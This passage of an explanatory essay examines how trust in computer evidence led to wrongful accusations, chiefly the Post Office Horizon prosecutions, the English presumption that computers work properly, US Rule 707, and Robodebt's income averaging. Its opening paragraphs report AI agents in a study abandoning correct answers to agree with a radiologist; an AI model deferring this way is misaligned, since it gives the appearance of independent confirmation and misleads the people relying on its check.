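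An agent that defers adds little as a second opinion. Suppose one system answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 950 right, and a second system is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the first's. If the second system works without the first's answers, it will agree with 855 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones, so the answers they share are right 99.4% of the time. Suppose instead that the second system is given the first's answers and switches in 80% of the cases where it would have disagreed, roughly as Roy and colleagues' agents did for the radiologist. It will then agree with 931 right answers and 41 wrong ones, so the shared answers are right 95.8% of the time, barely better than the first system's 95% alone. Someone who took the agreement for independent confirmation would expect about 6 errors in every 1,000 shared answers, but there would be about 42.

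The institution has to keep the second system's first answer, without letting the system revise it, and send any disagreement to a person. Answering first isn't enough, because Roy and colleagues' agents gave the right answer and then abandoned it. Even with this safeguard, 99.4% would be too optimistic for two models that learned from much the same text, since they may make the same mistakes without seeing each other's answers.

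## The Post Office Horizon prosecutions

When the Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run its local branches, the accounts that showed money missing came from its Horizon computer system. Fujitsu, which supplied and ran Horizon, provided the assurance that those accounts were right, so this assurance was not an independent check.

### What Horizon recorded

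The Post Office introduced Horizon in late 1999 to replace paper accounts. The High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) describes a system that handled about 6 million transactions a day, nearly all of them simple arithmetic. If a customer paid £8.40 for a book of stamps, Horizon took one book off the branch's stock and added £8.40 to the cash the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period the sub-postmaster counted the money:

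shortfall = cash Horizon expected − cash in the branch

The same shortfall can appear because someone stole money, because a clerk gave a customer too much change, or because Horizon calculated the wrong expected balance.

Horizon used double-entry bookkeeping, which records each transaction in two places so that the changes cancel out. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert witness, explained that a mistake in one place upsets the balance and is easy to trace. But if the software records a whole transaction twice, the books still balance. The error shows up only when someone counts the cash, and it then looks as if cash is missing.

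### A fault that multiplied cash

The Dalmellington bug, named after a Scottish branch, could make Horizon record one cash delivery several times. In October 2015 a sub-postmaster took £8,000 in cash to an outreach branch, a part-time service for a place without its own post office. She pressed Enter to record the delivery, but the screen didn't move on, so she kept pressing it. Horizon recorded a new delivery each time, four in all. Its records therefore showed deliveries of £32,000 instead of £8,000, and a shortfall of £24,000 when no cash was missing.

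The sub-postmaster could see only her own record of the payment. The Post Office could compare it with the sending branch's record, which showed a single payment of £8,000, and then issue a correction. Fujitsu found 112 such incidents at 88 branches, and the Post Office or the branches had corrected most of them. But when an error was missed, the sub-postmaster depended on the Post Office to look for it. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) dates the bug's effects to 2010–2015.

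### The contract and the helpline

The standard contract made sub-postmasters pay for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for any losses their assistants caused, but not for money that had never existed. In practice, the Post Office demanded payment unless the sub-postmaster could explain the shortfall, which was often impossible without Fujitsu's records.

From 2005, Horizon let a sub-postmaster with a shortfall at the end of a trading period either pay it or accept it as a debt to the Post Office. The system had no button for disputing the shortfall. To do that, she had to telephone a helpline, and she had to complete the accounts before the branch could carry on trading as normal.

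Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop and post office in Hampshire, rang the Post Office's helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000. She followed the instructions she was given, and the shortfall doubled. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, rang the helpline 91 times. The Post Office sued him for about £26,000. He couldn't afford a lawyer for the trial, lost in 2007, and went bankrupt with a bill of £321,000 for the Post Office's legal costs.

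### Why an innocent person might plead guilty

A sub-postmaster who could not cover a shortfall could keep the branch open by declaring cash she didn't have. Many did this and hoped that the error would correct itself. If auditors then arrived, they found a shortfall and a signed false statement, so the sub-postmaster appeared to have committed false accounting even if no money was missing.

The Post Office's own investigators interviewed her, and its lawyers decided whether to charge her. It needed no special power to do this, because anyone in England and Wales can bring a private prosecution. The organisation claiming to have lost the money therefore also ran the investigation and controlled much of the evidence.

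The Post Office charged Hamilton with stealing about £36,000, although its investigator had reported finding no evidence of theft. It dropped that charge when she agreed to plead guilty to false accounting and repay the money, on the understanding that she would not blame Horizon in court. She avoided prison, which would have been a real possibility if she had gone to trial for theft and the jury had believed Horizon's records over her word.

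Guilty pleas made under this kind of pressure are weak evidence of guilt. Suppose 80% of guilty sub-postmasters and 50% of innocent ones would plead guilty. Someone who thought a defendant was equally likely to be guilty or innocent should raise their estimate of the probability of guilt from 50% to only about 62% after a guilty plea (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5)). The Post Office, however, could count each plea as another case in which Horizon's figures had been correct.

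### The trial of Seema Misra

Seema Misra took over a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, in 2005 and had shortfalls almost immediately. She suspected her employees of stealing, borrowed money to cover the gaps, and eventually signed accounts that overstated the cash. In January 2008 auditors found the branch about £74,000 short. Misra pleaded guilty to false accounting but denied theft, so a jury tried her on the theft charge at Guildford Crown Court in October 2010.

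Seema Misra's lawyers asked for Horizon's transaction data and for information about its known faults. They received data for only part of the period, and judges refused her applications to stop the case over the missing material. Her computing expert, Charles McLachlan, suggested ways Horizon might have produced the shortfall, but he couldn't test most of them without more access. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who gave evidence for the prosecution, said he had found no sign of a computer problem at her branch.

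In his summing-up, the judge reminded the jury that there was no direct evidence that Misra had taken any money. He also asked whether they accepted the prosecution's case that Horizon was a tried and tested system, in use at thousands of branches for years. The jury convicted her of theft. She was eight weeks pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

The prosecution's point about thousands of branches was true, but it did not show whether theft had caused a particular shortfall. If Horizon had corrupted just one transaction in a million, it would have been 99.9999% accurate and still have made about six errors a day, or roughly 2,000 a year. A jury deciding a theft case needs to know how often an unexplained shortfall of that size comes from theft rather than something else. Horizon's record on ordinary stamp sales is little help in estimating this, especially when the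 Post Office picked out the branch because its figures were abnormal.

The jury also didn't hear about a fault that Post Office and Fujitsu staff were discussing at the time. The "receipts and payments mismatch" bug could make a discrepancy disappear from a sub-postmaster's screen while it remained in the Post Office's central accounts. It affected about 60 branches, mostly between August and October 2010. Notes from a meeting about the bug record concerns about a "loss of confidence in the Horizon System" if the bug became widely known, and about a possible effect on legal cases in which branches disputed Horizon's data. Jenkins had written a technical note on the bug in September, and the Post Office's legal department received it days before Misra's trial began.

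That bug cannot have caused Misra's shortfall, because it belonged to Horizon Online, a version introduced in 2010, after she had lost her branch. It still mattered, because the prosecution's case rested on Horizon's general reliability. The older version she used, Legacy Horizon, also had faults. The jury heard about one of them, the Callendar Square bug, in which counters in the same branch stopped sharing records and a clerk could accept one transfer of cash twice. Jenkins said it had not affected West Byfleet. The Post Office's side later argued that the bug had ended by 2006, but the High Court found that its effects lasted until 2010. The court also listed several other Legacy Horizon bugs whose dates overlapped with Misra's time at the branch. Her conviction was eventually overturned, but not because anyone had matched one of these bugs to her £74,000 shortfall.

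### Remote access to branch accounts

The prosecutions relied on a process of elimination. If Horizon was sound and only the sub-postmaster and her staff could enter transactions, a shortfall had to be their fault. For years the Post Office insisted that nobody else could alter a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster knowing.

This was false. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, testified that the company's support staff had regularly changed branch data remotely, and the Post Office had to correct its own witnesses' evidence. The High Court's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) found that Fujitsu could insert transactions into branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. In Legacy Horizon, an inserted transaction could carry the sub-postmaster's own user ID.

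Because Fujitsu staff had remote access, a log entry with Misra's name on it did not prove that she had made it, and an investigator could not rule out outside changes just by showing that nobody else had been at the counter. Fujitsu staff often used this access to repair faults, and it doesn't mean that they stole the money or caused most of the shortfalls.

### How the sub-postmasters proved it

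Individual defendants had failed to get Fujitsu's records, but 555 claimants, led by the former sub-postmaster Alan Bates, got them by suing the Post Office together in a civil case funded by outside investors. Their expert, Jason Coyne, worked through thousands of internal fault reports and entries in Fujitsu's Known Error Log, which described problems and how support staff should handle them. The Post Office had resisted handing over the log, and its barrister had called it a red herring.

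In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls in branch accounts and had done so many times. He considered 29 bugs, errors and defects, dating from 1999 to 2018. According to his summary, five of these had no effect on branch accounts. He found that Legacy Horizon was "not remotely robust", that the first version of Horizon Online was only slightly better, and that the version in use by 2019 was much more reliable. The claimants' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), concluded in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that the case showed the importance of arguing a realistic position with careful evidence.

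The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, but legal and funding costs left the claimants with only about £20,000 each. The civil ruling didn't overturn any convictions. Hamilton, Misra and others had to take their cases to the Court of Appeal, which quashed 39 convictions in April 2021.

The court allowed the appeals because failures of investigation and disclosure had made a fair trial impossible, and because prosecuting the appellants at all was an affront to justice. It said the Post Office had effectively reversed the burden of proof by treating a Horizon shortfall as a real loss and leaving defendants to show that it wasn't. Three other appeals failed in the same judgment because the court thought the evidence against those defendants did not depend on Horizon.

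Hundreds of people had still not appealed, some because they wanted nothing more to do with the courts. After an ITV drama, *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, caused a public outcry in January 2024, Parliament passed a law that May to quash most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own law. Ministers accepted that quashing the convictions together would probably clear some people who had stolen money. The alternative was to make several hundred innocent people, many of them old or ill, wait for separate hearings.

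### What belief explains and what concealment explains

Belief in the computer helps to explain why the prosecutions succeeded. Juries convicted people although nobody had traced the missing money, defence lawyers advised clients to plead guilty, and Misra suspected her own staff before she suspected Horizon. These people had no reason to protect the Post Office and had not seen the Known Error Log. (Courts also started from a rule that computers work properly, though how much that rule contributed is disputed.)

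Excessive faith in the computer explains much less well what happened after people inside the Post Office learned of specific faults. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that Jenkins had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of, and had breached his duty as an expert witness. Jenkins later told the public inquiry that nobody had properly explained that duty to him. In August Clarke wrote again, after hearing of an instruction to shred minutes of meetings about Horizon's problems. The Post Office brought few prosecutions after that, but Misra's lawyers did not see the July advice until late 2020, ten years after she was convicted of theft and seven years after Clarke wrote it.

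Some officials may have hidden faults because they believed in Horizon. If they were sure that the system was basically sound and that most defendants were thieves, they would have seen a single bug as an embarrassing exception that a guilty person could exploit. After Misra's conviction, a Post Office lawyer hoped it would deter others from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon". The lawyer seems to have thought the complaints were bogus, although that doesn't excuse withholding evidence.

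A conviction in a case like Misra's seems to have required both that the jury trusted Horizon and that it never saw Fujitsu's fault records. The records would have given jurors good reason to doubt the £74,000 shortfall. Even without them, jurors who didn't trust Horizon would have wanted some sign of stolen money. The distinction matters for prevention because warning juries about computers would not have given them the records.

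### How many people, and who prosecuted them

News reports give several totals because they count different things. By the most commonly cited count, the Post Office obtained about 700 convictions between 1999 and 2015, and other prosecutors, including the Crown Prosecution Service and the Scottish authorities, brought another 283 cases. Together these make up most of the "around 1,000" wrongful prosecutions that Rowe mentions in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*.

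The problem went beyond one company with the power to prosecute. Public prosecutors, who were supposed to be independent of the Post Office, also relied on its figures and witnesses. With the Post Office's support, the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for alleged benefit fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). The 2024 Act excluded the department's cases because the government argued that they rested on other evidence.

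Many more people were harmed than were convicted. By the end of September 2026, about £1,731 million in compensation had gone to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. That is an average of at most £124,000 each. Most of these claimants were never charged with a crime, but many had paid the Post Office for shortfalls that Horizon may have shown in error.

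The public inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its report in July 2025, covering the scandal's effects on victims and their compensation. At least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, and at least 59 others considered suicide, of whom ten attempted it. Witnesses also described bankruptcy, broken marriages, illness and neighbours who treated them as thieves. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that Legacy Horizon could make errors, while the organisation maintained the "fiction" that the system's data was always accurate.

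The volume on who was responsible had still not appeared by late November 2026. The police were then focusing on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 under caution, but prosecutors had yet to receive the completed files they need to decide on charges. Rowe reports that the police, who had 135 investigators, had earlier said they would need 210 to finish those files by late 2027 or early 2028.

### The dispute over Capture

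Between 1992 and 2000, some Post Office branches used Capture, an earlier accounting program for personal computers. In 2024 the consultancy Kroll found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture, like Horizon, had created shortfalls.

The Criminal Cases Review Commission's *Third Post Office 'Capture' conviction referred by CCRC* describes a case much like the later Horizon ones. Narinder Aujla ran a branch in Dudley, and discrepancies appeared about a year after he began using Capture. He covered the small ones with his own money. When they grew, the helpline told him to roll them over to the following week, and the total rose each time. After an audit found £10,000 missing, a court convicted him of theft in 1998 and he went to prison. He then repaid the £10,000 in instalments.

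The commission investigates possible miscarriages of justice and can send cases back to the Court of Appeal. By November 2026 it had referred three Capture convictions and one involving another early system, the Automatic Payment Terminal. In the spring it had about 30 more cases under review. The 2024 Act doesn't cover any of these cases.

Flinders reports in *Post Office to contest Capture conviction appeal despite chairman support* that in May 2026 the Post Office was contesting all three pre-Horizon appeals then before the court. Its chairman, Nigel Railton, had told MPs in January that a law should overturn the Capture convictions together. Christopher Hodges, who chairs the board that advises on compensation, called the two positions irreconcilable in substance and described the Post Office's stance as "inexplicable and unconscionable" in a letter published in Computer Weekly's *Post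 Office objection to Capture appeals is 'inexplicable and unconscionable'*.

The Post Office replied that it has legal duties as the original prosecutor and must help the court with the particular facts of each case. This argument has some merit. The three failed appeals of 2021 show that faulty software doesn't make every conviction wrong, and a finding that Capture probably caused some shortfalls doesn't establish that it caused a particular one. But a former sub-postmaster may find it very hard to prove what a program did on one computer in the 1990s, and Parliament had already chosen to clear some guilty Horizon defendants rather than make the innocent ones prove their cases.

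Some evidence against Capture existed at the time. In 1997 solicitors for Patricia Owen, a sub-postmaster accused of stealing £6,000, commissioned a report from a computing consultancy, which found several faults that a user would not necessarily notice. A court still convicted her the following year. She died in 2003, and her case did not reach the Court of Appeal until October 2025.

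## The legal presumption that computers work properly

Since 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Lawyers call this a rebuttable presumption because evidence can overturn it. Sarah Sackman, then a justice minister, summed up the rule in the Ministry of Justice's public call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), as "the computer is always right" unless someone can show it is not. Before 2000, the law started from nearly the opposite position.

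### What section 69 required

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could accept a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact only if the party relying on it showed two things. The first was that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking that improper use of the computer had made the document inaccurate. The second was that the computer had been working properly at the relevant times, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

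If a shop wanted to use its till records to prove a theft, for example, someone had to give evidence about the till. Without that evidence the records were inadmissible, even if the defendant did not know whether the till was faulty.

The section had a weakness, though, because a computer running a badly written program may carry out every instruction correctly and still produce a wrong total. A witness who had seen no sign of trouble could honestly tell the court that the computer was working properly.

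### Why Parliament repealed it

As computer records became common, prosecutors found it harder to prove that every machine had worked. The Law Commission, an independent body that recommends changes to the law, reported in 1997 that the section served "no useful purpose". It recommended repeal without a replacement because judges already presumed that mechanical instruments were in order unless there was evidence otherwise. The Commission took "mechanical instruments" to include computers. Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and it took effect in 2000.

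The barrister Stephen Mason, who co-edits a textbook on electronic evidence, notes in *Counsel* magazine that the Crown Prosecution Service, the Director of Public Prosecutions and the Post Office had all wanted this change.

The Commission saw that the change could be unfair to defendants. It asked how realistic it was to expect the defence to produce evidence of a fault "without any knowledge of the working of the machine". It answered that courts would demand very little from someone who couldn't be expected to produce more. It believed that no court would convict a person merely for failing to produce evidence she couldn't get, and the vast majority of the people it consulted agreed.

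James Christie, who has written several articles on the presumption, later compared the Commission's papers with the works they cited. According to Mason, Christie concluded that the Commission "misunderstood, or misrepresented" the main sources it listed as favouring repeal, and that its experts had all wanted courts to focus on whether computer evidence was reliable. Mason asks why the Commission misrepresented them, but Christie's wording allows that it may have misunderstood them.

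Mason's (2025) response to the Ministry, *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, adds that the Commission based its recommendation on simple breath-alcohol testers. A technician can check a breathalyser, which measures one thing, against a sample of known strength, but this method doesn't work for a national accounting network because it handles countless combinations of transactions and may go wrong on only a few of them.

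### Who has to prove what

The two rules differ most when neither side knows anything about the computer:

| | Section 69 (until 2000) | Presumption (since 2000) |
|---|---|---|
| What the prosecution must show at the start | The computer worked properly and nobody had misused it, or any fault was irrelevant | Nothing about the computer |
| What the defence must show | Nothing | Some reason to think that the computer may not have worked properly |
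| If neither side has evidence about the computer | The court excludes the document | The court assumes that the computer worked |

Mason classes the English rule as an evidential presumption, so the defence only has to cast some doubt on the computer's output. The prosecution must then prove, to the criminal standard, that the output is reliable. Under a legal presumption, the defendant would have to prove that the computer was wrong.

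In a sub-postmaster's trial, the prosecution could produce a Horizon printout showing a £24,000 shortfall without offering any evidence about the software. To raise a doubt, the sub-postmaster would need some sign that Horizon could create such a shortfall. The best evidence would be Fujitsu's fault logs, so her lawyers would ask the judge to order their disclosure. The judge might want a reason to believe that the logs contained something relevant, but her lawyers could find one only by reading the logs.

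Mason says that judges often confuse the presumption with the rules on disclosure, and refuse requests for disclosure on procedural grounds or because of the claimed cost. A defendant also needs money, a qualified expert and enough technical knowledge to ask for the right records. The Commission had expected judges to ask less of the defence because of these difficulties. If they don't, the evidential presumption works much like a legal one. The Court of Appeal found something close to this in 2021, when it held that the Post Office had effectively reversed the burden of proof.

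### Whether computer errors are obvious

The case for repeal also rested on the assumption that most computer errors are obvious to the operator. This may well be true. People notice a crash, a blank screen or a bill for a million pounds straight away, and the Post Office or its branches corrected most of the known errors from Horizon's Dalmellington bug.

But the errors that people notice and correct rarely lead to a trial. Suppose a system makes 1,000 errors a year and staff notice and correct 980 of them. The assumption holds for 98%, but any wrongful prosecution will come from the other 20. A court needs to know what share of the errors in the cases that reach it were obvious, and that share could be close to zero.

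Horizon's operators could tell that something was wrong but not what it was, as Lee Castleton's repeated calls to the helpline suggest. With the "receipts and payments mismatch" bug, they couldn't even tell that there was a problem. When the operator is the defendant, a jury may treat her report of a fault as an excuse.

Mason also objects that the presumption treats hardware and software alike, although software causes the great majority of computer failures. A worn-out machine part tends to keep failing until somebody replaces it, so correct readings before and after an event give a court decent evidence that the machine worked in between. A software bug, however, can be present from the first day and take effect only when a user does certain things in a certain order. Correct results before and after an event are therefore weaker evidence if the transactions in between were unusual.

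### Whether the presumption caused the Horizon convictions

Mason calls the presumption "the cause of widespread injustice", because the people whom the Post Office prosecuted had no means of rebutting it. In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the press release for its call for evidence, the Ministry of Justice instead attributes the wrongful convictions to the prosecutors' "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". The Ministry adds that no change to the presumption could protect against a party that misleads the court, but accepts that a change could better equip defendants to question computer evidence.

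There is little direct evidence of the presumption being used in court. Graham Smith, a lawyer at the firm Bird & Bird, pointed out that outside road traffic cases, almost no reported judgments show a party explicitly relying on it. Mason accepts this, but argues that the prosecution used the presumption in Seema Misra's trial and that a shortage of reported cases doesn't prove that nobody invoked it. The second argument is reasonable, because a rule that everyone takes for granted may never come up in a judgment, and many sub-postmasters pleaded guilty.

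Misra's trial supports the Ministry's account better than Mason's. The prosecution called the Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins to give evidence about Horizon, rather than relying on the presumption that the system was reliable. If section 69 had still been in force, the Post Office would probably have called him to give the same evidence, and the judge might well have admitted the figures. Misra would still have needed the fault records to challenge them.

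Courts convicted Patricia Owen and Narinder Aujla based on Capture in 1998, when section 69 was still law. If those convictions were wrong, the stricter rule did not prevent them, which also weakens the argument that the repeal is to blame.

The presumption probably mattered more in cases that never reached a trial. A lawyer advising a client on how to plead has to predict what each side will need to prove. Under section 69, in every contested case the Post Office would have needed evidence that Horizon worked, and defence lawyers could have questioned the witnesses who gave it. Under the presumption, the Post Office did not have to offer any such evidence unless the defendant found a reason to doubt Horizon.

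The presumption also made it less risky for prosecutors to withhold records. Because courts assumed that a system was reliable, prosecutors did not have to prove it, and gaps in the evidence counted against the defendant instead. Failures of disclosure seem to have done more damage than the presumption in the contested trials, but the presumption let prosecutors benefit from those failures.

The volume of material also makes it harder to rely on disclosure as the main safeguard. According to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, the average fraud case contains over 4 million documents. In July 2026 the Home Office accepted a recommendation to legislate so that police can use AI to review evidence. AI review could help defendants by finding a bug report that an officer would have missed. But if the AI overlooks the report, the defence may never learn that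 it exists, and the court will have no reason to doubt the computer that produced the evidence.

### The practical case for the presumption

Successive governments have defended the rule mainly because computer evidence is so common. Baroness Kidron, a peer who wants to change the rule, quoted two former ministers from different parties in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. Viscount Camrose had said that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch had warned that changing the rule could cause "unnecessary delays" in every type of court.

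The Ministry of Justice mentions driving offences, which courts handle in large numbers. It also notes that section 69 might cover text messages, emails and social media posts if Parliament brought it back today. A prosecutor in a harassment case could then have to prove that a phone worked properly even if the defendant agreed he had sent the messages.

This objection is strong against a rule that demands proof every time, but much weaker against one that requires proof only when somebody challenges the reading. Suppose 100,000 prosecutions a year depend on a device's reading, and proving that the device worked costs £200 per case. Proof in every case would cost £20 million a year. If 2% of defendants challenge the reading, and each challenge needs a £2,000 examination, the cost would be £4 million.

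The saving depends on how many people challenge. If 10% do, the two approaches cost the same, and a guilty driver has a reason to object if objecting is free and delays his trial. The practical dispute is therefore about how much a defendant should have to show before getting an examination. Courts will pay for thousands of pointless examinations if they ask for too little, but a person in Misra's position can't get one if they ask for too much.

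Mason proposes a two-stage process along these lines. The parties would first agree on which computer evidence is undisputed, such as emails they sent each other. For the rest, the court would order technical disclosure and an expert evaluation.

### Attempts at reform

In 2020 the minister Alex Chalk MP asked the barrister Paul Marshall to recommend changes. In 2021 Marshall, Mason and seven others published proposals for disclosing and validating computer evidence. But in May 2022 another minister, James Cartlidge, said that the government had "no plans to review the presumption", because the rule applied widely and evidence could rebut it.

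The Ministry of Justice reopened the question in January 2025, a year after the ITV drama about Horizon. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of automated fraud detection. It would exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, and gave text messages, photographs, breathalyser readouts and reports of data extracted from phones as examples.

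The line is hard to draw, because a breathalyser calculates its reading from a sensor's signal and the program that extracts messages from a phone can contain bugs, as Mason objects. The consultation closed in April 2025, and the Ministry promised to publish a summary of the responses "in due course". Almost a year later, Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords he thought the subject had ended up in the "too hard to deal with" category (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

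By then some peers were trying to change the law through the Victims and Courts Bill. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti moved Amendment 61, which would simply have reinstated section 69 (text reproduced by Parallel Parliament). The legal reform charity JUSTICE supported the aim in a briefing to Parliament and argued that AI and deepfakes made the change more important, as described in its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026).

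Her second attempt, Amendment 21, dealt with the objection about delay. Under the text in Parallel Parliament, a court could admit computer evidence in any of three situations:

- nobody challenged it
- it "cannot reasonably in the view of the court, be challenged"
- the court was "reasonably satisfied" that it was reliable

The amendment would also have abolished the common law presumption. It would have required rules of court to provide a reasonable opportunity to challenge computer evidence and to list the factors for judging its reliability and weight.

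Prosecutors could still have used undisputed emails and phone records without calling an expert. A defendant with a reasonable challenge would not have needed proof of a fault, because the court would have had to satisfy itself that the evidence was reliable. But a lot would have depended on what judges considered reasonable. A judge who trusted computers could have decided that untested ideas like those of Misra's expert were not a reasonable challenge, which would in effect have restored the presumption.

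Chakrabarti withdrew Amendment 21 on 10 March 2026 without a vote. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had met the minister and got the impression that she wanted to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. He conceded that this might be right but wanted the rules to cover the admissibility of computer evidence as well as hearsay. Kidron asked how someone harmed by a glitch could argue her case "without having proper access to the system" that produced the evidence. The bill became law on 29 April, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

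Two days later, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee considered a narrower change. Its *Minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer worked correctly. The committee then approved draft rules on hearsay, with adjustments, so that ministers could consult the peers who had spoken in the debate.

Hearsay is a statement made outside court that is used to prove that what it states is true. The draft rules concern two sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Section 117 covers business records. Section 129 covers outputs that depend on information supplied by a person, which a court can't accept unless someone proves that the information was accurate. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the aim as encouraging compliance with "existing statutory conditions".

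Better compliance could help a defendant if a clerk had typed the wrong amount, but it would do little if the program had mishandled a correct one, which was the main complaint about Horizon. The presumption would also remain, and Arbuthnot had objected to leaving that "absurdity" in place.

The next set of amendments, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, did not bring the draft rules into law. Made on 29 June, the amendments contain nothing on computer evidence and do not change the part on hearsay. Computer evidence was also not on the agenda when the committee met on 12 June to sign them.

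### Rules in France, Germany and India

Arbuthnot told the Lords that other countries already have stricter rules, relaying a summary from the minister's letter that Parallel Parliament records. According to the letter, a party in France must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. In Germany, systems must meet formal test protocols before a court can rely on their output. In India, evidence must go through a strict statutory authentication process. Arbuthnot said that criminal justice in these countries had not "ground to a halt".

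His observation weakens the prediction that any stricter rule would paralyse the courts, but one-sentence summaries of the foreign rules can't establish how well they work, because they don't show how often courts enforce the requirements or what meeting them costs. French and German judges also investigate the facts more actively than English judges do, so a test that suits their courts might be slower in England.

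It also matters what a country tests, because checking whether anyone has altered a document would expose a forged Horizon printout but not a genuine printout of a figure that Horizon had calculated wrongly.

### Proposed Rule 707 in the United States

American judges have been working on a related gap in their rules. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party that calls an expert to show that the testimony will help the jury or judge, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. The rule covers an expert who uses an AI system to reach her conclusion. It doesn't clearly cover a technician who types in a question, prints the answer and knows nothing about how the system works. A party might therefore avoid the reliability test by presenting the AI system's output without an expert.

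The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025) included a Rule 707 that would have extended the Rule 702 standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if that evidence would have counted as expert testimony coming from a person. The public could comment until 16 February 2026.

Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, describes mixed comments on the proposed rule in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). A few people thought the rule was premature because there was no problem yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found "machine-generated" too broad. Some wanted the rule to require advance notice to the other side, and some wanted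 separate standards for AI, though these would have meant one test for AI evidence offered with an expert and a different test for AI evidence offered without one.

They also disagreed about whether a court should ever admit AI evidence without an expert to vouch for it. Some said never, while others thought unbiased validation tests could be enough. Critics feared that a rule setting conditions for AI evidence without an expert would encourage more of it. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She seems to be right, since adding conditions can hardly make such evidence easier to use than it is with no clear conditions, though the rule could still make the practice look more respectable.

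The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new version applies only to artificial intelligence, requires notice, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. A note to the draft suggests that judges ask what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. The note also recommends that judges consider warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable "simply because it was produced by a machine".

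A low error rate might get an output admitted as evidence, but jurors would also need to know the base rate, as with the bank's fraud flags.

The redrafted rule has not gone out for public comment. Furman reports that the committee wanted technology experts to examine it first, at a meeting in autumn 2026, and advise whether the courts need such a rule. The judiciary's next batch of published proposals included only two evidence rules, 104 and 902, according to the District Court for the Northern Mariana Islands (2026).

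The same committee is keeping a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve, and it would work much like the English presumption. A party who claims that AI fabricated a recording would first have to produce evidence of fabrication. Only then would the other side have to prove that the recording was more likely than not authentic. The committee reasoned that otherwise anyone could force an expensive inquiry just by saying "deepfake". This is a fair argument for some initial burden, but that burden is easier to meet for a person who appears in a fake video than it was for a sub-postmaster. She may be able to prove that she was somewhere else, while a sub-postmaster had no comparable way to show what had happened inside Horizon.

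Rule 707 would probably not have helped her either. The redraft defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, whereas Horizon mostly added and subtracted. The original wording also might not have covered Horizon's accounts, because a witness who totals a branch's cash isn't giving expert testimony. Programs like Horizon would remain under the existing authentication rule, Rule 901, which requires evidence that a process "produces an accurate result". Furman notes that this threshold is significantly lower than the one for expert testimony.

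## False accusations by welfare and police systems

Unlike the Post Office, which had to take sub-postmasters to court to convict them, a welfare agency can usually declare that someone owes it money and start collecting. The person then has to disprove the debt, often without knowing how the agency calculated it.

### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australian unemployment benefit depends on how much the recipient earns each fortnight. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the government looked for overpayments with an automated process that became known as Robodebt. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the ruling that approved the latest compensation, describes how the process took a person's income from tax office records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the result with the income the person had reported.

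Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit. Averaging gives her A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 in every fortnight:

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

She truthfully reported no income while she was on benefit, but it now looks as if she hid A$13,000. To see what that would cost her, take a simplified benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. On the averaged figures, she was overpaid by A$450 a fortnight:

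false debt = 13 × 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$5,850

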